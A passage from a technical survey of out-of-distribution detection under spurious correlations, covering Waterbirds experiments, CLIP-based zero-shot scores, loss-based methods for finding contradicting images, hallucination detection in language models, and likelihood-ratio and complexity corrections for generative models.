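The digit task is a rare case in which a classifier relied almost entirely on the cue, in this case colour. Digit shape agreed with the label in only 75% of the training images. When colour agreed with the label in 70% of them, the classifier reached 69.7% accuracy on a test set without the correlation between colour and label. When colour agreed in 90%, its accuracy fell to 48.9%, about what a rule based on colour alone would achieve. The Waterbirds classifier retained much more information about the object. Its accuracy on a balanced test set fell from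 93.1% at r = 0.7 to 89.4% at r = 0.9.

A stronger correlation did not always make fully new inputs harder to detect. The AUROC of the MSP for such inputs fell from 97.0% to 91.5% on Waterbirds between r = 0.7 and r = 0.9, but it barely changed on CelebA and rose from 73.6% to 85.0% on the digits. The fully new digits were blue, and a blue digit contains no familiar evidence for a classifier that has come to depend on colour. This may be why the classifier's confidence became more useful for detecting them.

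The Mahalanobis distance was more stable as the correlation changed, but still poor on shared-background inputs. Zhang and Ranganath had suggested that background information in the features interferes with such scores, and they measured how much the features contained. A separate model could tell water from land using the network's features, with an AUROC of 92.1% at r = 0.7 and 93.5% at r = 0.9. The features thus contained about the same amount of background information in both cases, which fits the stability of the score.

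### Why the results for feature-based scores differ

Ming and colleagues found that feature-based scores generally improve detection. Zhang and Ranganath found that one such score, the Mahalanobis distance, can do worse than output-based scores, even on Waterbirds with a strong correlation. They attribute the disagreement to the choice of layers. They computed the distance only in the penultimate layer, which feeds the logits, while Ming and colleagues combined all layers, a method that requires some OOD images for validation.

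Either difference could matter. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures that the last layers may discard as irrelevant to the labels. A detector tuned on OOD images can also give the most weight to whichever layers separate those images from the birds. As Sastry and Oore designed it, the Gram matrix method uses all layers and needs no OOD images. It did best on Waterbirds, which suggests that the additional layers help even without tuning.

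The choice of layers matters mainly for shared-background inputs and makes little difference for fully new ones. Zhang and Ranganath's single-layer distance separated house numbers from Waterbirds images with an AUROC of 98.4% at r = 0.7, while the all-layer version averaged 99.5% over its three fully new sets.

The bare scenes may also inflate the all-layer scores, though neither paper tests for this. Every ID image in Waterbirds contains a bird pasted onto a photograph, whereas the empty scenes are unedited. Early layers could detect the hard outline around a pasted bird, and a detector could then recognise an empty scene by the missing outline. In deployment, photographs of gulls and boats would both lack this outline, so the advantage would disappear.

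### Vision-language models

The networks discussed so far learned the task from the Waterbirds labels. CLIP is a vision-language model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Its image encoder and text encoder are trained to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "this is a photo of a gull", and picks the sentence whose vector is most similar to the image's. This use is called "zero-shot" because it requires no training on the task.

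Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned these similarities into a detection score, maximum concept matching (MCM):

MCM(x) = max_k exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

where s_k is the cosine similarity between the image and the sentence for class k, and τ is a temperature. This is the MSP with similarities in place of logits, so its negative logarithm is again a predicted-label loss. They tested it on Waterbirds with the same empty scenes as in the ResNet-18 experiments.

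| Score with CLIP | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP after fine-tuning on Waterbirds | 39.57 | 90.99 |
| Mahalanobis distance, pretrained image features | 2.21 | 99.55 |
| MCM, zero-shot | 5.87 | 98.36 |

The zero-shot score nearly eliminates the failure on these images. With ordinary photographs of 200 bird species as ID data, MCM had an average FPR95 of 7.09% over four common OOD sets. The comparison is rough because the ID images differ, but the empty scenes no longer appear harder than other unfamiliar images.

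Ming, Cai and colleagues attribute the MSP's poor result to fine-tuning, which exposes the model to the correlation in the training set. The Mahalanobis distance complicates this explanation, because it did best even though its class means also come from the training images. A more precise explanation is that the MSP did poorly because fine-tuning fits the model's outputs to the correlated labels. The Mahalanobis distance leaves the pretrained features unchanged, and MCM uses no training labels.

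Later work with other networks found similar results. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* measured an AUROC of only 62.3% for the MSP on the Waterbirds scenes with a pretrained ResNet-50, while a nearest-neighbour score on the same network's features achieved almost perfect separation. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, particularly for feature-based scores. Output-based detection was thus still unreliable in 2025 for classifiers trained on correlated labels, even when their features contained enough information for detection.

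### How far the zero-shot results extend

New objects that resemble known ones are harder to detect than an empty lake, where a model that can recognize birds only has to detect that there is no bird. Ming, Cai and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes as ID data and twenty similar classes as OOD data, with pairs such as dog and wolf. The Mahalanobis distance on CLIP features accepted 78.3% of the unfamiliar images, while MCM accepted only 5.0%. MCM does much worse with a long list of classes. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) reports that, with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, MCM accepted 79.3% of the images in NINCO, the manually checked OOD set.

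Even the result for empty scenes varies between evaluations. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites another evaluation on Waterbirds in which MCM had an AUROC of 90.31% instead of 98.36%, and attributes the difference to a different operating range.

Some newer zero-shot methods give "neither" a share of the probability, which an ordinary softmax cannot do. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced NegLabel, which adds a large set of words unrelated to the known classes. Its familiarity score is the share of the softmax that goes to the known classes:

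S(x) = Σ_i exp(s_i/τ) / [Σ_i exp(s_i/τ) + Σ_j exp(n_j/τ)]

where the s_i are the image's similarities to the known classes and the n_j its similarities to the added words. An empty lake can now match a word such as "lake" instead of having to be one of two birds. The paper reports that NegLabel outperforms MCM on shared-background inputs. *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2024), which extends the method, also tests on Waterbirds with bare backgrounds as the OOD images.

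The added words can also cause the opposite error. In an example from Ansari and colleagues, a photograph of a bee on a flower has a CLIP similarity of 0.302 to the known class "bee" and 0.319 to the added label "tickseed sunflower". If these were the only two labels, "bee" would get a probability of about 0.15 at the usual temperature of 0.01. The detector rejects the photograph even though the bee, a known object, is plainly visible. It could reject a photograph of a gull on a lake for the same reason.

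Ansari and colleagues address this by also comparing the image with the text "bee and tickseed sunflower". The similarity is 0.344, higher than for the flower alone, which suggests that the bee is in the picture. Their method lowered the FPR95 on NINCO to 62.0%, so it still accepted most of those unfamiliar objects.

A more basic objection to zero-shot tests on Waterbirds is that they leave out the cause of the problem, because the model never sees the training set in which water predicts the label, as *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out. The model may still have learned other correlations from its captions. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes object-background associations, such as zebras with grassland and sharks with water, as a dominant source of spurious correlations in vision-language models. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*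 (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) likewise describes the image encoders of CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 as vulnerable to correlations between objects and their backgrounds.

Both papers study classification, so they do not show that these models accept unfamiliar objects on familiar backgrounds. A closer equivalent of the Waterbirds test would use a cue from the model's pretraining. For example, a zero-shot detector with "shark" among its classes could be tested on photographs of open water with no shark and of boats on the same water.

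## Known objects on contradicting or new backgrounds

A gull in a bamboo forest has a correct class, unlike a boat at sea, so anyone who knows the label can compute its true-label loss. When the classifier in the toy model relied on the background, this loss was high but the predicted-label loss was low. True-label loss can therefore help find contradicting backgrounds in a labelled dataset, but predicted-label loss can miss them in deployment, where labels are unavailable. A gull on plain grey is a milder case because the background cue is absent rather than misleading.

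### Finding contradicting images with labels

The method in *Just Train Twice* looks for minority images among a classifier's mistakes, so nobody has to label the backgrounds. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, summarise it in three steps:

1. Train a weaker auxiliary model on the labelled training set.
2. Collect the images that this model misclassifies, and treat them as stand-ins for the underrepresented groups.
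3. Train the final model with more weight on those images.

They cite *Learning from Failure* (2020) for the same general approach. With two classes, an image is misclassified when its true-label loss exceeds 0.69, so step 2 is equivalent to thresholding the loss. A model that had learned only the background would misclassify exactly the 240 Waterbirds training images in which the bird and background don't match.

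A real network also makes other mistakes. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained misclassified 40% of the test images in its worst group and 2.7% overall, with each group weighted by its share of the training set. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, it accounts for about 17% of the mistakes, roughly fifteen times its 1.2% share of the training set, but most of the mistakes would still come from other groups.

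The same network had memorised its training images, including the exceptions, so step 2 would have found nothing. The auxiliary model must therefore be too weak, or trained too briefly, to memorise the few minority images, which Delzer and Bender describe as easy to overfit. Another option is to score labelled images the network has not trained on.

Choosing how weak to make the auxiliary model is difficult without a good validation set. A validation set of 1,000 images with the training proportions would contain about 12 waterbirds on land, so one more mistake would lower the accuracy for that group by about 8 percentage points. Delzer and Bender warn that having so few minority images makes tuning unreliable, and that earlier evaluations often used many more of them for validation than a practitioner would have.

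A high true-label loss can also mean that the label is wrong. Suppose 2% of the Waterbirds labels were incorrect. A model that used only the background would have a high loss on 235 correctly labelled minority images and 91 mislabelled majority images, so 28% of the high-loss images would be label errors. The 5 mislabelled minority images would have a low loss, because their wrong labels match their backgrounds. Someone still has to look at the high-loss images to find out why their loss is high.

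### Difficulty scores and contradicting images

Some methods for shrinking a training set rank its images by difficulty and keep a subset, called a coreset. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested whether such rankings also separate images that contradict a cue from images that agree with it. One of their scores, EL2N, is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

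EL2N(x) = ‖p − y‖₂

where y has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. With two classes this equals √2 · (1 − p(true label)), so it ranks images in the same order as the true-label loss. Another of their scores is the entropy, which with two classes gives the same ranking as the predicted-label loss. On Waterbirds, comparing EL2N with entropy therefore amounts to comparing the two losses.

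Both scores ranked contradicting images substantially better than chance on all five main datasets. Entropy may have worked without labels because the network had already trained on these images with their correct labels, and so may have classified many of them correctly but with less confidence than the rest. Part of this signal should carry over to new images, because the two logits tend to be closer together when a bird conflicts with its background. Entropy misses images in which the background far outweighs the bird.

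A third score, the forgetting score, counts how often during training the network learns an image and then gets it wrong. Because the score covers all of training, it can still be high for an image that the network eventually memorises. On Waterbirds, its average precision was 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random order. The improvement was smaller on a dataset of urban and country cars, where the cue is an object next to the car (13.8% versus 5.0%), and smaller still on photographs of cats and dogs, where the cue is the setting (35.9% versus 30.4%).

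Distances in a pretrained network's feature space did much worse. The distance to the centre of the image's own class had an average precision of 5.2% on the cars and 35.0% on the cats and dogs, and fine-tuning the features hardly changed this. Such distances did give some signal on Waterbirds. The results may be generally poor because a contradicting image contains nothing unfamiliar. An image of a dog indoors has the features of a dog and of a room, and both are common in training images.

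Dharmasiri and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the selected images. With 40% of the Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy was 58.2% for a random selection, 74.6% for the images with the highest EL2N scores and 30.2% for those with the lowest. A selection balanced using the true group labels reached 83.3%. Selecting high-loss images thus gave much of the benefit of knowing the groups.

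The same procedure failed on CelebA, with blond hair as the class and gender as the cue. The highest-scoring 40% of images gave a worst-group accuracy of 38.3%, compared with 58.9% for a random selection and 79.0% for the lowest-scoring 40%. On Waterbirds, the advantage also disappeared for very small subsets. The highest-scoring images produced very poor classifiers at 2% and 5% of the data, and leaving out the top 3% of scores improved worst-group accuracy. Mislabelled and very unusual images also get high scores, and they make up a larger share of a small selection.

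### Abstaining on low confidence

Selective classification is a common precaution when labels are missing. The classifier answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the remaining images go to a person. This method ranks images the same way as a detector based on the predicted-label loss, but its purpose is to avoid wrong answers rather than to find unfamiliar inputs.

Whether abstaining helps a minority group depends on how strongly the classifier relies on the background. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class. This example assumes that the margin is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in every group. The classifier abstains when its confidence is below 88%, that is, when the margin is between −2 and +2. The table gives results calculated for three invented mean margins.

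| Group | Mean margin | Accuracy without abstaining | Share answered | Accuracy on answered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | +4 | 97.7% | 84.3% | 99.8% |
| Minority, moderate reliance on the background | +0.5 | 59.9% | 33.2% | 68.2% |
| Minority, strong reliance on the background | −2 | 15.9% | 52.3% | 4.4% |

When the classifier relies moderately on the background, abstaining makes its answers for minority images more accurate, but it refuses to classify two thirds of those images and only a sixth of the majority images. When it relies strongly on the background, abstaining makes its answers for minority images less accurate. It is then usually wrong about these images, and more likely to be wrong when it is more confident, so removing the uncertain cases mostly removes the few correct answers.

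This failure does not show up in the average accuracy. If 5% of the images belong to the minority group, abstaining raises overall accuracy from 93.6% to 96.8%, even when the classifier relies strongly on the background. Someone who looked only at this average would recommend a threshold that lowers the minority group's accuracy from 15.9% to 4.4%.

In this model, the turning point is 50% accuracy within the group. Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 60% on Waterbirds, which is above that point and suggests the moderate case. But real margins may not be normally distributed, and a group can contain a cluster of confident mistakes even if the classifier gets most of its images right. Checking each group's accuracy at several thresholds would reveal such a cluster, but it requires labels for both the birds and the backgrounds.

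### Digits on shuffled and unseen photographs

Hidayat (2026) tested the same classifier on contradicting and new backgrounds in a small controlled experiment, which allows a direct comparison. The work, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, is a bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology. It measures accuracy rather than detection, but it shows how often a misleading background determines the classifier's answer.

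Hidayat placed black silhouettes of MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each of the ten digits had its own set of N photographs, so in training the photograph alone was enough to identify the digit. With a larger N there are more photographs to memorise, which makes the shortcut harder to learn. There were two tests with changed backgrounds:

- In the shuffled test, the photographs were the ones from training, but Hidayat reassigned the sets between the digits. This corresponds to a contradicting background.
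- In the unseen test, the photographs had not appeared in training. This corresponds to a new background.

The main experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with squared error as the training loss. Hidayat compared single networks with ensembles that average the probabilities of eight separately trained networks. The background-follow rate is the share of shuffled images for which the classifier predicts the digit that the background photograph accompanied in training.

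| Test | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| N = 8, shuffled: accuracy | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| N = 8, shuffled: background-follow rate | 26.9% | 16.3% |
| N = 4, shuffled: accuracy | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| N = 4, unseen: accuracy | 45.7% | 67.6% |

The follow rate needs a baseline. For eight networks at N = 8, the accuracy and the follow rate add up to 104.7%, so some predictions must count towards both, which is possible only if the shuffle left some digits on their original photographs. A random shuffle of ten sets leaves one set in place on average. If that happened here, even a perfect digit recogniser would have a follow rate of about 10%. On that assumption, the ensemble reduced the excess over this baseline from about 17 points to about 6.

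At N = 4, the eight networks were 25.5 points more accurate on unseen photographs than on shuffled ones. A misleading cue therefore seems to do more harm than a missing one, as in the toy model. Hidayat cautions that the tests are not directly comparable, because unseen photographs also change what the backgrounds look like. But unfamiliar scenery would probably lower accuracy, so it is unlikely to explain why the networks did better on unseen photographs.

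Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. For very small N, the follow rate was close to 100% and adding networks did not help, because they all followed the photograph. When the networks make different mistakes, an ensemble's confidence might also reveal a contradicting background, since disagreement lowers the averaged probability of the top class. Hidayat did not measure confidence, so this is a conjecture.

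The choice of training loss mattered more than the ensemble. At N = 8 on the shuffled test, squared error beat cross-entropy by 33.1 points with one network and by 51.1 points with eight. By subtraction, cross-entropy's accuracy was about 38% with one network and 37% with eight, so the ensemble did not improve it. At N = 64, where the shortcut was hard to learn, cross-entropy was 2.7 points better.

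This is not enough evidence for replacing cross-entropy in general. Both losses used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, which may have suited squared error better. The cue was also perfectly reliable in training, whereas the standard Waterbirds set contains 240 exceptions. Larger networks relied on the photographs even more at N = 8, perhaps because they could memorise more backgrounds. Two residual networks had accuracies of 13.0% and 26.6%. Hidayat excluded runs of these networks that had not fitted the ordinary test images, which may bias that comparison.

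### Confident mistakes in language models

Language models can also give confident wrong answers because of a spurious cue. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied hallucinations (plausible but false statements). They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on biographies of 10,000 of them. The cue was a person's surname, which determined the attribute with probability ρ. Otherwise, the attribute was random.

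To test detection, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 people from the training texts and created unknown people by changing their middle names. They asked for each person's birthplace and tested whether a detector could distinguish answers about the original people from answers about the invented ones. An unknown person with a familiar surname corresponds to a boat on a familiar ocean, so this test concerns inputs with shared backgrounds more than inputs with contradicting ones.

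Their detectors included perplexity, which for an answer of N tokens (words or parts of words) is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ_i log p(x_i | x_<i))

where x_<i stands for all the text before token i. If the model always picks its most probable next token, the logarithm of the perplexity is the average predicted-label loss. The other detectors used the entropy of the token probabilities, a score from the attention layers, and a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

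Some of these detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their AUROC fell sharply as ρ rose, and most performed poorly at ρ = 0.9. The same happened with SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that Wang and colleagues trained further on the biographies. In a variant where the wording of the question was the cue, perplexity's AUROC was nearly 100% without the correlation but collapsed as the correlation grew. The linear probe also deteriorated, so access to the internal representation did not solve the problem.

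Training a model to answer "I don't know" didn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues added questions about unknown people, paired with this answer, to the fine-tuning data. With a stronger cue, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer about known people. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters showed the same decline.

They then looked for the effect in existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They could not control the cue here, so they measured how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. One question was which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to in 2020. The model's answer was the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.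 The overlap with the phrase "computer scientist" was 0.0785 for the wrong answer and 0.0099 for the correct one. This resembles a contradicting background because a correct answer exists but a strong association favors a different one.

Models were more confident, and repeated the same answer more consistently, when the overlap was high. That alone is not a fault, because a strong association may often be right. But for two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 model, the detectors also became worse at separating right from wrong answers as the overlap rose. Among the 20% of questions with the highest overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance. These questions may differ from the rest in other ways, so the biographies give stronger evidence for a causal effect.

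Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem for kernel regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. In their model, the label is +1 with probability 99% in one region, −1 with probability 99% in another, and random elsewhere. With enough data, a predictor that generalises well gives outputs close to ±0.98 throughout the two predictable regions, even for inputs it has never seen, so no confidence threshold below 0.98 would flag those inputs. A predictor that memorised the training examples and returned zero everywhere else would make new inputs easy to detect, but it would not generalise.

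The theorem is about telling seen inputs from unseen ones. In the predictable regions, a confident answer to an unseen input is correct 99% of the time, as long as the correlation holds. High confidence is therefore reasonable under the training distribution, but it becomes a problem when the test distribution contains many more exceptions, as the balanced Waterbirds test set does.

### New backgrounds

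A classifier that relies on a background cue tends to lose confidence when a new background lacks that cue, as the toy model did for the gull on grey. This drop in confidence can serve as a warning, but making the classifier more robust would remove both the warning and the need for it. The warning is also unreliable, because a new background that resembles water or forest could make the classifier more confident, whether or not its prediction is correct.

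In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) examine a related loss of sensitivity, which they call "domain-sensitivity collapse". It occurs in classifiers whose training images all come from a single domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue or satellite photographs. All classes share the general appearance of the domain, so representing that appearance does not help the network predict the label. During training, the network keeps the directions in feature space that separate the classes and suppresses the others.

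In a linear example, let an image be x = y·a + s, where y is the label (+1 or −1), a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is everything unrelated to the label. The network computes features z = Ax, and training penalises large entries in A. Keeping any part of s increases the penalty without improving the predictions, so some optimal A discards every direction orthogonal to a. If a new image differs from a familiar one by a shift δ in such a direction, then Aδ = 0, so both images have identical features and no score computed from those features can distinguish them.

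Trained networks came close to this in six of the eight datasets. Yang and colleagues measured the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary. A ResNet-50 trained on six types of colon tissue had an effective rank of 5.2, although its feature vectors had 2,048 entries. The exceptions were the datasets of rock and waste photographs, where images within a class varied so much that the network retained many more directions.

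The paper also gives an upper bound on how far the MSP or energy scores of familiar and unfamiliar images can differ:

difference ≤ ‖W‖ · ε + L · η · τ

Here W contains the weights of the last layer, and ε is the difference between the two kinds of image in the directions that separate the classes. τ is the size of the features in the other directions, η measures how strongly the last layer responds to those directions, and L is at most 2. If ε and τ are both small, the scores must be nearly the same. The bound gives no reason to expect a small ε for a given unfamiliar image. A new background that activates the features for one of the classes would make ε large and could change the scores considerably.

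The unfamiliar images came from other domains or from held-out classes of the same domain. The table shows the percentage of familiar images that a detector wrongly flagged when its threshold caught 95% of the unfamiliar ones, averaged over the eight datasets. This is the reverse of the FPR95 in the earlier tables, so the two sets of values are not comparable.

| Network and score | Other domains | Held-out classes |
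|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet-50, MSP | 51.31 | 73.01 |
| Trained ResNet-50, energy | 52.69 | 73.92 |
| Trained ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance | 25.55 | 70.12 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, Mahalanobis distance | 22.30 | 68.30 |
| Frozen DINOv2, Mahalanobis distance | 1.09 | 81.21 |

The frozen DINOv2 network, which was not trained on the single-domain labels, detected other domains almost perfectly. Fine-tuning it for classification raised its false-alarm rate from 1.09% to 22.30%, which supports the claim that classification training suppresses information about the domain. But the frozen network was the worst of the five at detecting held-out classes. A detector that is sensitive to an image's overall appearance may still miss an unfamiliar object.

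To combine the strengths of both, Yang and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 to classify and also to predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. For other domains, the false alarm rate fell to 13.94% with the Mahalanobis distance and to 42.18% with the MSP. For held-out classes, the rate with the Mahalanobis distance fell to 59.07%, which is still high.

These results apply only indirectly to a gull on a grey background. The images from other domains included house numbers and chest X-rays, which differ from the training data in their objects as well as their backgrounds. Waterbirds also differs from a single-domain dataset because its backgrounds vary and predict the label, so representing them helps the network classify images. A closer test would be to train a bird classifier on photographs from one lake and then test it on photographs of the same species at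 an airport.

If a classifier's logits do not depend on the background, its loss, confidence and energy cannot be used to detect a new one. Its features may still contain information about the background, and those of a separate frozen network very probably do. If the classifier recognises the gull at the airport, flagging that image is a false alarm by Ahmed and Courville's standard. An operator may still want to know that the camera has moved, because the classifier's robustness to this particular background is untested.

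When a new background keeps appearing, the operator has reason to label a small sample of the new images and compute their true-label loss. If the loss is low, the operator can accept the background as familiar, and if it is high, the classifier was still relying on the old backgrounds.

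## Losses that need no class labels

Some models, unlike classifiers, train on a loss that depends only on the image, so a detector can compute the exact training loss without a label, as easily for an unfamiliar boat at sea as for a familiar gull. But the background can still mask the boat's effect on the loss, because the loss adds up contributions from the whole image, most of which is usually background.

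### Likelihood and reconstruction error

A generative model assigns a probability density p(x) to every possible image x. Training raises the density of the training images by minimising the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), which can also serve as the anomaly score. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN compute it one pixel value at a time:

−log p(x) = −Σ_d log p(x_d | x_<d)

where x_<d stands for all the values before x_d. Researchers often use base-2 logarithms and divide the total by the number of pixel values, which gives a loss in bits per dimension.

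An autoencoder compresses an image x into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error ‖r(x) − x‖², where r(x) is the reconstruction. A network trained only on familiar images should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) combines the two ideas. Its loss is an upper bound on −log p(x):

−E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

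The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution q of this image's code z is from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard normal.

### Why the background dominates

Suppose a generative model trained on photographs of birds receives two new images, with an object covering 10% of the pixels in each (invented numbers, in bits per dimension):

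| | Gull on choppy water | Boat on calm water |
|---|---|---|
| Object (10% of pixels) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Background (90% of pixels) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Whole image | 3.10 | 2.85 |

The boat's pixels are much less probable than the gull's, which adds 0.2 bits to the average. The calm water is easier to predict and subtracts 0.45 bits, so the boat photograph gets the lower anomaly score. A reduction of just over 0.22 bits per background value would have been enough to make its score lower.

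The boat is hard to detect even if boats and gulls appear on the same kinds of water. If the background loss varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, and nothing else varies, the whole-image loss has a standard deviation of 0.27 bits. If the losses are also normally distributed, the boat's extra 0.2 bits give an AUROC of only 70%.

This failure has a different cause from the label shortcut in a classifier, so breaking the correlation between birds and backgrounds does not fix it. At r = 0.5, a classifier gains nothing by using the water, but the water still fills most of the picture and contributes most of a generative model's loss.

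A generative model is also poorly suited to finding images whose background contradicts the object. In the standard Waterbirds training set, a waterbird is 19 times as likely to appear on water as on land. Even a perfect model of this distribution would give a waterbird on land only log₂ 19, or about 4.2, more bits of loss than one on water. At 3 bits per colour value, a 224 × 224 image with three colour values per pixel has a total loss of about 450,000 bits, so ordinary differences between scenes would hide the extra 4.2 bits.

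### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether generative models give unfamiliar images a lower likelihood. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow, a model that computes the exact likelihood through a series of invertible steps, had an average loss of 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on the house numbers of SVHN. Each image has 3,072 values, so the unfamiliar SVHN images had a higher log-likelihood by about 3,300 bits per image on average.

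A Glow model trained on the clothes of Fashion-MNIST also had a lower loss on unfamiliar images, with 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 2.958 on new clothes. PixelCNN and a VAE likewise had a lower loss on the unfamiliar set in both pairs. The problem was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. It was not symmetric, however, as a Glow model trained on SVHN did not have a lower loss on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN.

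An image can have a high likelihood without resembling the training data. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, for example, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed checking whether the likelihood is typical of the training data, so that an unusually high likelihood also counts as a warning. The test detected the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases.

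It would still miss a boat whose background exactly offsets its novelty. In the example above, water with a loss of 2.78 bits would bring the loss for the whole image to 3.10 bits, the same as for the gull photograph.

### Subtracting a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced the failure of PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, to the background. For the model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels in an image. Digits leave more of the picture black than clothes do. Ren and colleagues treat an image as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, and assume for simplicity that the two are independent:

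log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S)

Their method removes the first term without having to find out which pixels belong to it:

1. Train a full model p_θ on the familiar images.
2. Make noisy copies of these images by replacing each pixel value with a random different one with probability μ, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys much of the object's structure but preserves general statistics.
3. Train a background model p_θ₀ with the same architecture on the noisy copies, optionally with a penalty on large weights.
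4. For a new image, compute the likelihood ratio LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x), and flag the image if the result is low.

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Suppose the two models have the same loss on both kinds of water, and the background model has a loss of 5.5 bits on the gull and 6.0 on the boat. The ratio is then 0.15 bits per dimension for the gull photograph and zero for the boat photograph, however calm the water is. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern on Fashion-MNIST, where ratios were close to zero for digits and mostly positive for clothes.

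The table gives their AUROCs in per cent. The third test uses DNA fragments from ten known classes of bacteria and from sixty classes that biologists discovered later.

| Familiar / unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 8.9 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 9.5 | 93.1 |
| Known / later bacteria | 62.6 | 75.5 |

The ratio also beat the MSP of a classifier, which reached 73.4% on the first pair and 63.4% on the bacteria. The Fashion-MNIST test is a simple case of a shared background, since the clothes and digits both appear on black. The bacteria are a harder test because the known and unknown classes are related, and the improvement there was much smaller.

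The method depends on the amount and kind of noise. Ren and colleagues chose the noise level with a separate set of unfamiliar data, although they show that simulated data can replace this set. According to *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), no type of perturbation works on all datasets.

The background may also fail to cancel fully in natural scenes, because noise damages the texture of water and leaves as well as the shape of a bird. The full model would then predict familiar water better than the background model does, so comparing the two would remove only part of the advantage that the water gives an image of a boat.

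### Correcting for image complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that the likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until the image had a single colour, the likelihood rose at every step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed file size was between −0.90 and −0.96.

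Their score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the loss, both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A lossless compressor acts as a general model of images, so this is again a likelihood ratio, but it needs no second network. A simple image now counts as familiar only if it is even easier for the trained model than for the compressor. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 8.3% to 95.0% for SVHN and from 2.4% to 100% for single-colour images.

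The correction helps much less when the unfamiliar images are about as complex as the familiar ones. For CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes, the AUROC was 73.6% with Glow and 53.5% with PixelCNN++. A few of its classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10, so these figures are somewhat too low. Images of a boat and a gull on similar water would also differ little in complexity.

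The user has to choose a compressor to compute the score, although Serrà and colleagues describe it as free of parameters. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST was 99.7% with the FLIF format, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, newer generative models that create images by removing noise step by step. The paper proposes a complexity-corrected ratio for them, which performs comparably to the best detectors based on generative models.

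### Good scores for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to people's gestures. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for a similar reliance on unintended cues in three detectors that use no class labels: a kernel density estimator, which scores an image by its distances to the training images; an autoencoder; and a "deep one-class" model, which measures distance in a network's feature space.

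An anomaly detector can find defective products but base its anomaly score on the wrong pixels. The Clever Hans score measures this problem using product photographs in which annotators have marked the defective pixels. For each image, a map of how much every pixel contributed to the anomaly score is compared with a map of the marked defect. The Clever Hans score is the detector's AUROC minus the agreement between the two maps, which ranges from 0 to 100%. A high value means that the detector has this problem.

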